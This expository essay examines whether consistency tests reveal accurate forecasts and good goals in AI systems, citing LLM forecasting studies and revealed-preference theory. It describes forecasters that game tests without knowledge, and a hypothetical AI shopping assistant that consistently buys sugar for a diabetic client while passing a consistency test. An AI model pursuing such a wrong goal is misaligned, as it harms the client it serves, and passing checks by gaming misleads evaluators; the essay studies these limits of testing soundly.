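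A forecaster who is certain of one complete story about the future also passes every check. This dogmatic forecaster answers 100% to whatever is true in the story and 0% to the rest. One of Paleka and colleagues' question groups covers whether, before 2028, the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management, whether Canada will adopt a nationwide AI policy, and whether both will happen. If the story has the American law but no Canadian policy, the forecaster answers 100%, 0% and 0%, which satisfies the "and" check. For a question of the form "B given A", the forecaster gives the same answer as for B alone. If A is false in the story, any answer passes, because the checks multiply it by zero.

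Adding more consistency checks would not catch the dogmatic forecaster either. A story is a probability distribution with all its weight on one outcome, so by de Finetti's theorem no Dutch book can be made against it. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

The *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes (counted as 1 or 0), shows how bad such a forecaster can be. Lower is better. A constant forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A dogmatic forecaster whose story is wrong on every question scores 1, the worst possible, despite passing three more checks than the constant one. Adding checks rules out forecasters who ignore how the questions are related, such as the constant one, but a forecaster whose false story respects those relations passes however many are added.

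Forecasters similar to each of these have appeared in practice. When Dragonevskiy trained language models only to avoid Dutch books, half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with an added calibration term had near-zero incoherence but also near-maximal confidence on most items, a result he describes as partly "confident degeneration".

### Calibration and the base rate

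Once outcomes are known, an evaluator can do more than compare forecasts with each other. A popular test is *calibration*. It groups the days on which a forecaster gave the same probability of rain and checks how often it rained on them. A calibrated forecaster sees rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. If the forecaster said p on n(p) of t days, and it rained on a share ρ(p) of those, the calibration score is

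K = Σₚ (n(p)/t) × (ρ(p) − p)²

and a calibrated forecaster's score approaches zero over time. The dogmatic forecaster fails this test as soon as enough "certain" events haven't happened.

A forecaster can pass a calibration test by giving the base rate every day. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, saying 30% every morning gives a calibration score (K) of zero, though the forecast uses no information about that day's weather. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which rain and sun alternate. One forecaster says 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every sunny one, another always says 50%, and both score exactly zero. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, describe a forecaster who says 90% before every rainy day and 10% before every dry one. These forecasts are far more useful than a constant 50%, but their calibration score is slightly worse, at 0.01.

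The Brier score distinguishes these forecasters. Foster and Hart (2026) explain in *Proper Calibeating* that it is the sum of the calibration score and *refinement*, which measures how much the outcomes vary within each group of days that got the same forecast. In the alternating weather, refinement is 0.25 for the forecaster who always says 50% and 0 for the other two, so the Brier scores are 0.25 for the constant forecaster, 0.01 for the one who says 90% and 10%, and 0 for the perfect one. In the town with 30% rain, the base-rate forecaster's Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, all of it refinement. Foster and Hart associate expertise with refinement because a forecaster can guarantee calibration without any expertise.

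### How to pass without knowing anything

The base-rate forecaster has to know the base rate, which may change, but a forecaster can pass some tests without knowing it. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) starts with a weak test that only requires the average forecast to match the overall frequency of rain. To pass it, a forecaster can keep a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, and say 50% when the total is zero, 100% when it is negative and 0% when it is positive. After the first day the total is always either 0.5 or −0.5, whatever the weather, so after 1,000 days the average forecast is within 0.0005 of the frequency of rain. If rain and sun alternate, the forecaster still passes, even though every forecast after the first is completely wrong.

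Calibration is harder to fake, because it checks each forecast value separately. A forecaster with a predictable rule can't guarantee it, because an adversary who controls the weather could make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast value would then differ from the observed frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points. But in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes, with probability one. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not today's random draw.

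Foster and Vohra's later survey gives a short proof of a slightly weaker version. It treats forecasting as a game over a fixed number of days, in which the forecaster tries to minimize the calibration score and Nature tries to maximize it. The forecaster can only use the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any randomization, the forecaster could work out each day's true probability of rain and round it to the nearest allowed value. Over enough days, this keeps the expected score below 1/k. By the minimax theorem, neither side does worse by going first in such a game, as long as both can randomize. So the forecaster has a randomized strategy that achieves the same bound without knowing Nature's strategy.

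In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni showed that the problem extends well beyond calibration tests. Suppose a test gives its result after a fixed number of days, and anyone who reports the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then some randomized method, using no knowledge of the process, passes at least 95% of the time on every sequence of outcomes. The proof uses the same game. If Nature randomizes over several weather processes, the mixture is itself a weather process, so a forecaster who knew the mixture could pass at least 95% of the time by reporting its probabilities. The minimax theorem again implies that a randomized method can do as well without knowing the mixture.

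Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that can run forever but reject a forecaster based only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along the way. Shmaya extended it to practically every test that uses only this record (formally, every Borel test), even those that may not reject a forecaster in finite time.

Because an ignorant forecaster passes at least 95% of the time, the odds that a forecaster is informed rise after a pass by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Penalties for failing don't help much either. Suppose a buyer pays one dollar for a forecasting method and imposes a fine if it later fails the test. A fine above 20 dollars might deter an ignorant forecaster, who faces up to a 5% risk of failing, but informed experts can face the same risk and might also refuse. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the forecaster knows which tests the buyer might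 use and how likely each is. A random mixture of tests that pass forecasters who know the true probabilities is itself such a test, so an ignorant forecaster can pass it too.

The theorems assume that the forecaster knows the test, or at least the mixture, and tailors the forecasts to it. They don't show that an ignorant forecaster who makes no such effort will pass. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) point out in *A nonmanipulable test* that tailored forecasts can remain far from the true probabilities while having every property that the test measures.

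### Tests that can't be faked

Each reply to these results drops one of their assumptions. One option, which Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg considered, is to require a whole theory in advance instead of a daily forecast. The theory must give a forecast for every possible history, including histories that never occur. For each theory, the tester marks out a small set of outcome sequences to which the theory gives probability one, and rejects the theory if the actual sequence falls outside the set. Dekel and Feinberg proved that a test of this kind can defeat every randomized strategy on some sequences, but their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. In their 2009 paper, Olszewski and Sandroni constructed an explicit test without that assumption. A tester can get at least some of these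 extra predictions from a language model by supplying invented histories and asking what comes next.

Even so, the guarantee is weak. The ignorant forecaster fails on a topologically large set of sequences, but such a set can have a very small probability. For any finite list of candidate processes, the forecaster can arrange to pass with probability close to one under each of them. If the tester must also reject within a finite time, the wait can be extremely long, according to Foster and Vohra's survey.

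Another reply limits the forecaster's computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra described a fast test that reads the outcomes as a number followed by its factors, and fails anyone who gave a low probability to a correct factorization that then occurred. To pass without knowing how the outcomes are generated, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers, and no efficient way to do that on ordinary computers is publicly known. The forecasting method in Sandroni's theorem may therefore need far more computation than the test.

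The most practical option is to compare forecasters. A Brier score on its own is hard to interpret, because 0.25 is poor for alternating weather but the best anyone can expect for a fair coin, and the tester doesn't know which kind of process produced the outcomes. A second forecaster on the same questions provides a reference. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose *cross-calibration*, which groups periods by the pair of forecasts the two experts gave. If one expert repeatedly gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise when the other gives 30%, the actual frequency in those periods can't match both forecasts, so at least one expert fails.

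An expert who reports the true probabilities passes cross-calibration with probability one, whatever the others do. To pass alongside that expert, an ignorant forecaster has to stay close to the expert's forecasts on all but finitely many days. Feinberg and Stewart prove that any given strategy fails to do this for all but a topologically small set of true processes. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein found a test based on likelihoods that identifies, within a fixed time, which of two experts is informed.

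Both results depend on an informed expert being in the comparison. If there is none, a stricter version of cross-calibration still prevents two ignorant forecasters from passing together on nearly all sequences, but it also fails some true experts. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that this tradeoff is unavoidable. If a comparative test always accepts a forecaster who knows the truth, several forecasters who know nothing can each pass it without coordinating, whatever the outcomes.

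## Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

A forecaster can be perfectly coherent while being certain of a false story. But developers try to build accurate forecasters, and among those, the more consistent ones could well be more accurate. Consistency would then be a useful proxy for accuracy, which takes a long time to measure. In *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, notes that the best-known human tournament resolved only about 500 questions in four years. The company's own benchmark avoids the wait by having agents forecast events that have already happened, using a copy of the web frozen before the outcome. This doesn't work for ten-year forecasts, because current models learned what happened over those ten years from their training data.

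### Why inconsistency should go with error

Let e₁ be the error in a model's probability for an event, meaning the stated probability minus the true one, and let e₂ be the error in its probability for the opposite event. The true probabilities sum to one, so the stated ones miss one by exactly e₁ + e₂. The total squared error then splits into two parts:

e₁² + e₂² = (e₁ + e₂)²/2 + (e₁ − e₂)²/2

A negation test measures the first part. The forecasts of 70% that the bill passes and 60% that it fails exceed 1 by 0.3 when added, so the first part is 0.3²/2 = 0.045, and the total can't be lower than that, whatever the true probability. If the bill's true chance of passing is 55%, both forecasts are 15 points too high and the total is 0.045. If the true chance is 90%, the first forecast is 20 points too low, the second is 50 points too high, and the total is 0.29.

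The test cannot detect the second part. A model can be badly wrong and still pass if it overstates one probability by as much as it understates the other. FutureSearch argues that errors like this are hard to produce, because a consistent but wrong set of forecasts has to describe a different world coherently. Each forecast must be defensible on its own while all of them err in a coordinated direction. On this view, if an agent's individual forecasts are reasonable, coherence is most of what it still has to get right. FutureSearch requires the individual forecasts to be reasonable because an agent that always answers 50% would be "perfectly consistent and useless".

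Random errors show up only partly as inconsistency. If e₁ and e₂ are independent, average zero and have the same spread, the first part makes up half of the expected total. Noisier models are then both less consistent and less accurate, so consistency and accuracy should correlate somewhat. According to FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast*, human forecasters whose probabilities for related questions fit together also forecast the individual questions better, and giving coherent forecasters more weight can beat a simple average of the crowd by as much as 30%.

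### The correlation across models

Paleka and colleagues compared the size of each forecaster's violations on their ten checks with its Brier score. The forecasters were language models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, several run both with and without an instruction to reason first. They started from 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles, all about events after the forecasters' training data ended. For most forecasters, they ran each check on 200 groups of related questions built from the platform questions and 300 built from the news questions.

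They measured violations both by a bettor's guaranteed profit and by a noise-adjusted score, which divides each violation by the random variation expected in the forecasts. The table shows the correlations with the Brier score. A positive number means that larger violations go with worse forecasts. The last column shows again how a forecaster who always answers 50% does on each check.

| Check | Platforms, profit | Platforms, noise-adjusted | News, profit | News, noise-adjusted | Always 50% |
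|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 | fails |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | fails |
| And | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 | passes |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 | passes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 | passes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 | passes |
| But | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 | fails |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 | passes |
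| Expected evidence | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 | passes |
| Or | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 | passes |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 | |

Consistency correlates with accuracy here, but how strongly depends heavily on the check. On the news questions, when profit is the measure, the three checks that the constant forecaster fails have the highest correlations. A cautious model can pass the other seven by staying near 50%, which may be why they are less informative. The pattern is weaker on the platform questions, where the "but" check has a correlation of only 0.20.

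These correlations come from 14 forecasters on the platform questions and 12 on the news questions. If we treat the forecasters as independent, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.76 to 0.97 for the highest correlation (0.92) and from −0.77 to 0.27 for the lowest (−0.36). So results on the conditional check are almost certainly correlated with accuracy in this group, while the negative correlation for negation could easily be due to chance. These intervals are too narrow, because some forecasters are the same model with a different prompt.

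Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, because weak models that are both inconsistent and inaccurate would inflate the correlation. But the filter would also remove a consistent forecaster that is confidently wrong. An evaluator who wants to use consistency to judge forecasts about 2028 can't apply this filter, because Brier scores require known outcomes.

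Andrews and Sarkar found a closer match between consistency and accuracy in newer models. Across 15 models and 100 combinations of stock and date, the rank correlation between incoherence and Brier score was 0.91. Incoherence varied about a hundredfold, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in incoherence and 32 in Brier score.

That narrow range makes the correlation harder to interpret. The models forecast whether the next day's return, divided by the stock's recent standard deviation, would fall in particular ranges. If returns follow a bell curve with that spread, a forecaster who knows only this would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on the 14 events. Some of the 15 models scored better than that and some worse, so knowledge about particular companies can do little to improve scores on this task. The correlation may mostly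 reflect how well each model turns 60 past returns into sensible frequencies, a skill that helps with both coherence and accuracy. Several models' training data also extended past the dates in the sample, so memorized outcomes may have affected their Brier scores.

A model's incoherence also depends on the prompt. Adding an irrelevant remark could raise GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence tenfold. One of the largest increases came from a remark in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. Incoherence also rose when the prompt named the company, and rose further when it added a news headline, although these details are relevant and should, if anything, help a forecaster. Random variation wasn't the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five runs. Andrews and Sarkar haven't shown that the ranking of the 15 models would stay the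 same under other prompts.

FutureSearch compared nine agents on 1,430 yes/no questions. Each agent was a recent model that spent several minutes researching every question. To measure consistency, FutureSearch had a reviewing model look for groups of forecasts that implied an implausible picture of the world and revise them. An agent counted as more consistent if the reviewing model moved its forecasts by fewer percentage points per question. FutureSearch chose this measure over counting broken rules of probability because frontier agents rarely break the simple ones outright. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) likewise reports excellent scores for most models on two such rules.

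The most accurate agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, needed 0.96 points of revision per question, and the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed 2.04. The rank correlation across all nine agents was 0.85. A rough 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.97 if the agents were independent, but some share an underlying model. The measure also depends on the reviewer's knowledge. An agent needs little revision if its forecasts are close to what the reviewer finds plausible, so part of the correlation may come from comparing each agent with another capable forecaster.

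### From many models to one

General ability can produce all of these correlations. A more capable model understands the questions better, makes fewer slips and knows more about the world, so it scores better on both consistency and accuracy even if neither affects the other. Paleka and colleagues checked this by correlating their forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated more strongly with Brier scores, at 0.62 to 0.85 on the platform questions and 0.49 to 0.66 on the news questions, but with so few forecasters the difference is uncertain.

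This matters most when a developer wants to compare similar models. FutureSearch proposes consistency for this purpose, because Brier scores couldn't separate the four agents behind the leader. But the correlation shrinks when the candidates are more alike. If r is the correlation in a varied group, and the consistency scores of a narrower group have only a fraction u of the original spread, then a standard formula gives the new correlation as

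r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For r = 0.85 and u = 0.25, the formula gives about 0.37. It assumes that the relation is linear and that the data are equally scattered around it throughout. Choosing or training models for consistency can weaken the relation further through Goodhart's law, as Paleka and colleagues warn about their own metrics.

Consistency scores separate similar models more often than Brier scores do. FutureSearch's measure distinguished 26 of 36 pairs of agents, against 22 for accuracy. This shows that the measure is precise, but not that the more consistent agent in each pair is the better forecaster. In Andrews and Sarkar's data, at least 69 pairs of models differ clearly in coherence but not in accuracy, so the outcomes can't confirm that the more coherent model in those pairs forecasts better.

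How much a passed check should raise confidence in a single forecast depends on how often that model's wrong answers pass, as in the Bayesian calculation for passed tests. A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models doesn't measure that rate, and two models with the same average accuracy can differ widely in it.

For long-range questions, the evaluator also has to assume that a correlation found on short-range questions still holds. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead and measured an incoherence of 0.007 to 0.008, over three times the figure for the next day. That measurement is valid, but nobody can compare it with accuracy until those days arrive.

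A model can also become more accurate without becoming more consistent. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that common methods for improving a model's calibration left its violations of the probability rules unchanged. Models that appeared well calibrated still gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time.

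### Errors that line up without effort

FutureSearch's argument assumes that coordinated errors are unusual. Some evidence suggests that different models, at least, err together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure overstates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who both knew every true probability would have perfectly correlated errors without either making a mistake.

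Estimation questions with fixed answers avoid that difficulty. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on rough numerical estimates. The models tended to miss the same items in the same direction, even though nobody had coordinated them. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods less sensitive to extreme items.

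These correlations are between models answering the same question, whereas FutureSearch's argument is about one model answering related questions. But a single false belief can easily affect all of a model's related answers. Suppose a model overestimates how quickly legislatures act. It gives a law a 40% chance of passing by 2028, a 60% chance of not passing by then, and a 50% chance of passing by 2030, when the true chance of it passing by 2028 is 10%. A model can produce consistent forecasts like these, each of which looks defensible, by reasoning correctly from a wrong premise.

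Other shared errors do break the rules. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of a "yes" outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If a model does this however the question is worded, it overestimates the probability of both an event and its negation, so the two add up to more than 100% and the model fails the negation check.

### Repairing forecasts by logic

If inconsistency causes inaccuracy, making forecasts consistent should improve them, and for a complete set of related forecasts, it must. For example, the nearest consistent pair to the bill's forecasts of 70% for passing and 60% for failing is 55% and 45%, which sums to 100%. Switching to that pair reduces the total squared error by 0.045 whatever the outcome, from 0.45 to 0.405 if the bill passes and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it fails.

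The guarantee covers the pair of forecasts, but a user may care only about the first question. If the bill passes, the squared error on that question rises from 0.09 to about 0.20. Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts treats both original forecasts as equally good, so a good forecast can get worse when it is averaged with a bad one.

Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster that makes repairs of this kind. For each question, it generates related questions, gets a base model's forecasts for all of them, works out the prices a bettor would move them to, and returns the adjusted forecast for the original question. The adjusted forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other. If the base model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of that paraphrase, the adjusted forecasts for the first two are about 55% and 65%, because each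 is averaged with the forecast for its own paraphrase. Repeating the procedure narrows the gap.

The researchers tested four repairs on GPT-4o-mini, running each for up to four rounds. The table shows average violations and Brier scores on the news questions after the fourth round.

| Repair | Violation on targeted check | Violation on conditional check | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
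| None | | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every repair reduced violations on the checks it targeted. The effects on accuracy and on other checks were mixed, and Paleka and colleagues conclude that neither reliably improved. Repairing negation nearly eliminated negation violations but made the forecasts less accurate and doubled the violations on the conditional check. After this repair, violations rose on all three checks that a constant forecast of 50% fails and fell on five of the seven that a constant 50% passes, which suggests that the repair pushed forecasts toward 50%. That would happen if the model often answered "probably" to both a question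 and its negation.

The paraphrase and expected-evidence repairs improved the Brier score by 5% and 6%. These repairs also average several forecasts, which reduces noise, so the improvement may not come from consistency.

### Repairing forecasts by judgement

FutureSearch's reviewing model improved the Brier scores of all nine agents by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant. Most questions had no related ones to compare with, so the model left those forecasts unchanged. The average gain on the forecasts it changed was 0.0048. The less consistent agents generally gained more, and the rank correlation between the amount of revision and the gain was about 0.8. These results come from the benchmark FutureSearch uses to develop its forecaster, and the company acknowledges in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that a team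 can overfit such a benchmark.

One of FutureSearch's examples shows how this repair differs from ArbitrageForecaster's. An agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. The forecasts obey the consequence rule because 7% is less than 8%, so a logical repair changes nothing. But they imply an 87.5% chance that Russia invades Austria if it invades any European country other than Ukraine. Anyone who knows some geography can see that this is far too high, and that the 7% is further off than the 8%. FutureSearch suggests raising the 8% a little and lowering the 7% a lot.

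So the reviewer relies on knowledge about the world, both to find the problem and to decide which forecast to change. The size of its gains doesn't prove that judgement works better than logic, since FutureSearch used different models and questions from Paleka and colleagues. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches directly in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web, on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. For each question they generated several related ones, such as its negation and a series of stricter or looser versions, and GPT-5.1 forecast each separately. Its forecasts were still quite inconsistent. The probabilities it gave for an event and its negation typically added up to about 22 percentage points above or below 100%.

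Yuan and colleagues then adjusted the forecasts in several ways. In some versions they fine-tuned a smaller model on earlier questions with known outcomes, usually with an added penalty for inconsistency. The table shows changes from the original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements. "Sums" covers probabilities that should add up to one, and "ordering" covers events that imply each other.

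| Method | Brier score | Violations, sums | Violations, ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 reconciles the numbers, without the original reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 revises after reading the original reasoning | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Fine-tuned model with the original reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
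| Same, without the original reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Same, with the reasoning but no consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |

Of the two methods that achieved perfect consistency, one improved the forecasts slightly and the other made them worse. GPT-5.1 was much more accurate when it read the reasoning behind the forecasts, even though it left most of the inconsistencies in place. For the fine-tuned model, removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain in accuracy but hardly affected consistency. Removing the consistency penalty made the forecasts less consistent but did not significantly change the Brier score. Most of the extra accuracy therefore came from the evidence in the reasoning.

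Judgement alone isn't enough either. GPT-5.1's forecasts got worse when it reconciled the numbers without that evidence, even though it was instructed to use its view of how likely the events were and to avoid arbitrary adjustments. A reviewer can use an inconsistency to find numbers that need checking, but has to know something about the events to choose which one to change.

GPT-5.1's original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.152 on the questions and 0.176 on their negations, although a consistent forecaster would score the same on both. Averaging the two answers without further information treats them as equally good, so it mixes a better forecast with a worse one. This may also be why ArbitrageForecaster's negation repair reduced accuracy.

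Repair by judgement can also introduce consistent errors. FutureSearch's *World Modeling* explains that the company's system applies one view of the underlying factors to all related questions. For example, forecasts of OpenAI's revenue and of when it will go public would rest on the same assumptions. Every related forecast can improve if those assumptions are right, but wrong assumptions give independent forecasts a common error, which makes them more consistent and less accurate.

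## Consistent choices in pursuit of the wrong goal

A system that acts on someone's behalf needs goals as well as beliefs, and a tester can check its choices for consistency too. The method comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to infer what people want from what they buy, now called *revealed preference*. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they apparently like the first at least as much as the second. If the second basket was also cheaper, they must strictly prefer the first, because they could have bought the second and something extra with the money left over.

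The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) rules out certain loops in these comparisons. Let pₜ be the prices in week t and xₜ the basket bought that week. Basket xₜ ranks at least as high as xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, meaning that xₛ would have cost no more than the shopper spent in week t, and strictly higher if xₛ would have cost less. Choices violate GARP if a chain of these rankings leads back to its starting point and at least one ranking in the chain is strict.

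In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved *utility function* explains them. A utility function gives every basket a score, and it explains the choices if each chosen basket has the highest score the budget allowed. "Well-behaved" means that the score has no jumps, rises as quantities grow, and doesn't rise faster and faster. If a utility function explains the choices, they can't contain a loop that violates GARP, because each basket in the loop would score at least as high as the next, and the one strict ranking would make some score higher than itself. Conversely, a tester who finds no such loop can always construct a goal that fits the choices.

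### Twenty-two kilograms of sugar

Suppose an AI assistant has $12 a week to spend on sugar and vegetables for a diabetic client, and it spends everything on sugar. A careful human shopper with the same budget buys mostly vegetables, but in week 2 mistakenly orders 5 kg of sugar and 2 kg of vegetables instead of 1 kg of sugar and 10 kg of vegetables.

| Week | Sugar, per kg | Vegetables, per kg | Assistant buys | Careful shopper buys |
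|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 12 kg sugar | 2 kg sugar, 5 kg vegetables |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 6 kg sugar | 5 kg sugar, 2 kg vegetables |
| 3 | $3 | $3 | 4 kg sugar | 1 kg sugar, 3 kg vegetables |

To check GARP by hand, we work out what each of the assistant's baskets would have cost in each week.

| Prices in | Basket 1 (12 kg) | Basket 2 (6 kg) | Basket 3 (4 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $12 | $6 | $4 |
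| Week 2 | $24 | $12 | $8 |
| Week 3 | $36 | $18 | $12 |

In week 1 the assistant could have bought either of the other baskets and kept some money, so it ranks basket 1 above both. In week 2 it could have afforded basket 3 but not basket 1, and in week 3 it could have afforded neither of the others. The ranking is 1, 2, 3, with no loop, so the assistant passes. It would pass with any number of weeks and any prices, because in any given week it could afford another week's all-sugar basket only if that basket contained no more sugar than the one it bought.

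The utility function that explains these purchases is the number of kilograms of sugar. Afriat's theorem also provides a way to construct one from the data. We look for a score uₜ for each basket and a positive number λₜ, the value of a dollar in week t, such that for every pair of weeks

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

Such numbers exist whenever GARP holds, and the utility of any basket x is then the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ). For the assistant, scores of 12, 6 and 4 work with dollar values of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. With s kilograms of sugar and v of vegetables, the three expressions are s + 2v, s + v/2 and s + v, and the smallest is s + v/2. So the purchases fit an assistant that ignores vegetables and also one that values a kilogram of them at half a kilogram of sugar, and both goals are bad for the client.

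The careful shopper fails the consistency test. At week 1 prices, the week 2 basket would have cost $5 + $4 = $9, and at week 2 prices, the week 1 basket would also have cost $9. In each week the shopper turned down the other basket although it was $3 cheaper, so the shopper strictly prefers each basket to the other, which no utility function can explain. Yet the shopper bought 8 kg of sugar over the three weeks, while the assistant bought 22 kg, and the shopper bought less than the assistant even in the week of the slip.

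GARP gives only a pass or a fail. To measure how far choices are from passing, economists mostly use Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*. It counts a comparison only if the rejected basket would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and the index is the largest e at which the choices satisfy this weakened axiom. The careful shopper's two conflicting comparisons each involve a basket costing 9/12 of the budget, so the shopper's index is 0.75, while the assistant's is 1. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) interprets an index below 1 as inefficient spending, but the efficiency is relative to whatever goal fits the choices best, so the assistant's index of 1 means that it wasted no money if its aim was sugar.

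The index can also miss a violation that depends on an exact tie in cost. If the shopper had bought 4 kg of each good in week 1, that basket would have cost exactly $12 in week 2 as well. The choices would still violate GARP, but any e below 1 removes the tied comparison, so the index would be 1. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem, because exact ties have probability zero.

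### How often random choices pass

A test is informative only if inconsistent choosers usually fail it, a property called *power*. In *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, Bronars (1987) proposed measuring power as the share of simulated shoppers who violate GARP when they pick a random point on each budget line.

The three weeks of sugar and vegetables are a weak test of consistency. Week 3 can't contribute to a violation, because anything the shopper could afford that week was affordable in the other weeks with money to spare. To violate the rule, the shopper must therefore buy less than 4 kg of sugar in week 1, when the maximum is 12 kg, and more than 4 kg in week 2, when the maximum is 6 kg. A random shopper does each of these a third of the time and both a ninth of the time, so 89% of random shoppers pass.

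Real experiments use more budgets. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) applied Bronars' method to two of them. In an experiment on sharing money with a partner, 75% of random choosers violated GARP, compared with 9% of the real subjects. In an experiment on gambles, 91% of random choosers and 44% of the real subjects violated it.

Adding goods usually makes a test easier to pass, even though the test looks harder. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) gives an example with two budgets in which 82% of all possible choices satisfy GARP with two goods and 95% with three. In simulations with price variation like that in grocery data, more than 90% of random choosers passed a test with ten budgets and nine goods. Even with 50 budgets, the pass rate reached 95% by 20 goods. Pass rates rise because random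 choosers usually spread their spending thinly when there are many goods, whereas a loop requires at least one basket concentrated on goods that were relatively cheap in another week. To increase power, a tester should therefore add budgets that cross each other before adding goods.

Random choosers may also be the wrong comparison. Andreoni and colleagues point out that if the budgets cross far from where people choose, the test will rarely detect inconsistency, however often random choosers fail it. They describe an alternative that uses artificial subjects, whose choice on each budget is drawn from the choices real subjects made on that budget. In one example with two people and two budgets, random choosers fail about 12% of the time, while the artificial subjects fail 25% or 0%, depending on what the two people chose. If we ran the sugar assistant a hundred times and mixed its choices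 in this way, no artificial subject would fail, because all the runs would be identical.

A consistency test with high power against random choosers still can't detect a wrong goal that is pursued consistently. Suppose a design catches 99.9% of random choosers and passes every consistent one. A pass then multiplies the odds that a chooser is consistent rather than random by 1,000, compared with 9/8 for the three weeks above. But the sugar assistant and an assistant that buys what the client needs both always pass, so a pass doesn't change the odds between those two.

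### GPT-3.5 on a budget

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the consistency of GPT-3.5-turbo's choices. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. The test had four versions, each with 100 runs and a different pair of goods: two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for oneself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The average efficiency index was between 0.997 and 0.999, and between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each version had no consistency violations. Human subjects given the same tasks averaged 0.963 to 0.985 on the index.

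The result depended heavily on how the choice was presented. The original prompt gave prices as the amount of a good that one point buys. When Chen and colleagues instead gave the number of points that one unit costs, which leaves every budget unchanged, the average index fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. Offering eleven points on the budget line instead of a free choice lowered it to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's consistency also fell, but by a smaller amount.

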